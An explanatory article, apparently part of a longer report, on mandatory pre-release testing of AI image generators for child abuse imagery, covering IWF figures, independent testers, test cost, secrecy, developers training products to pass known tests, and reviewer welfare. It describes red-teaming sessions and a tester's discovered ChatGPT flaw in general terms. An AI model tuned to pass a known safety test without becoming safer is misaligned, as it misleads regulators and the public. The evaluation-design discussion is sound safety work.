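The IWF wants developers to build safeguards into image generators and test new models thoroughly before release, according to Watson. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, backed calls in Parliament for binding legislation, and the charity has also urged the EU to act.

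These figures show a serious problem, but not how many of the images a test before release would have prevented. The government's factsheet describes offenders who take ready-made models and train them further on abuse images. Testing a hosted product such as ChatGPT would not affect those models. Testing a downloadable model before release could matter more, because the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards. That test would have to include attempts to retrain the model, which the session test described here does not.

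White Circle wants independent bodies to run mandatory tests, so that AI companies are not the only ones checking their own products. It would profit from such a requirement, but its argument still has some force. A developer chooses the prompts, the grader and the results to publish, and small choices like these can change a reported rate several times over. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has said that "nothing is off the table" for further regulation, but that the government would judge any proposal by whether it made British people safer.

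Cost is a weaker objection than it may seem. The adaptive sessions, ordinary sessions and comparison group in the example would need at most 4,800 requests in total, and OpenAI generated 6,944 images to test one mode of Images 2.0. Preparation and human review would add to the cost, which would be harder for a small company to afford. Proving a very low failure rate would cost much more, because a tester would need about 3,000 sessions without a single violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 1,000 fails.

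Secrecy is a harder problem, because outsiders cannot check a result without details of the test, but publishing prompts that work would help people misuse the product. Kharlapenko and colleagues withheld even their grading criteria for hate and suicide, but promised to release the other criteria and their test system. A developer could publish the counts, the budget, the length of the sessions and the grader's error rates without revealing any prompts. An independent body could inspect the rest in private.

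Developers who knew the goals and the grader of a mandatory test could also train a product to pass without making it much safer in other sessions. Changing the goals for each test would help, but it would make results from different years harder to compare. The tester could keep a fifth of the goals to measure the trend and replace the rest. If a product improved on the old goals but not on the new ones, the developer had probably prepared for the test.

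### The people who look at the images

Human review improves the test but can harm the reviewers. Jim Nightingale, who found the second ChatGPT flaw, said that some of the images left him shaken and in tears. Academic studies can involve far more material. For Leng and colleagues' benchmark, two people each judged 4,717 picture stories, of which about 4,300 were hateful.

Platforms often protect their reviewers with hash matching, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so that nobody has to look at those images again. This does not help much in a test of an image generator, because the generated pictures are new and have no match.

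A better design can reduce the number of pictures human reviewers see. The 200 adaptive sessions would produce up to 1,600 turns. If reviewers looked at the flagged pictures and a random sample of 300 others, they might see a quarter of the total. Stopping a session once a picture scores 3 also spares them the later turns.

Reviewers can look at small, blurred or black-and-white versions first and open the full picture only when they cannot decide. Blurring may hide the detail that separates a score of 1 from a 2, so the tester should check on a small sample whether it changes the scores. Employers should also limit the hours spent on this work, let people decline particular categories without giving a reason, and pay for counselling. The budget should include these costs from the start, because tired or distressed reviewers will probably also make more mistakes.
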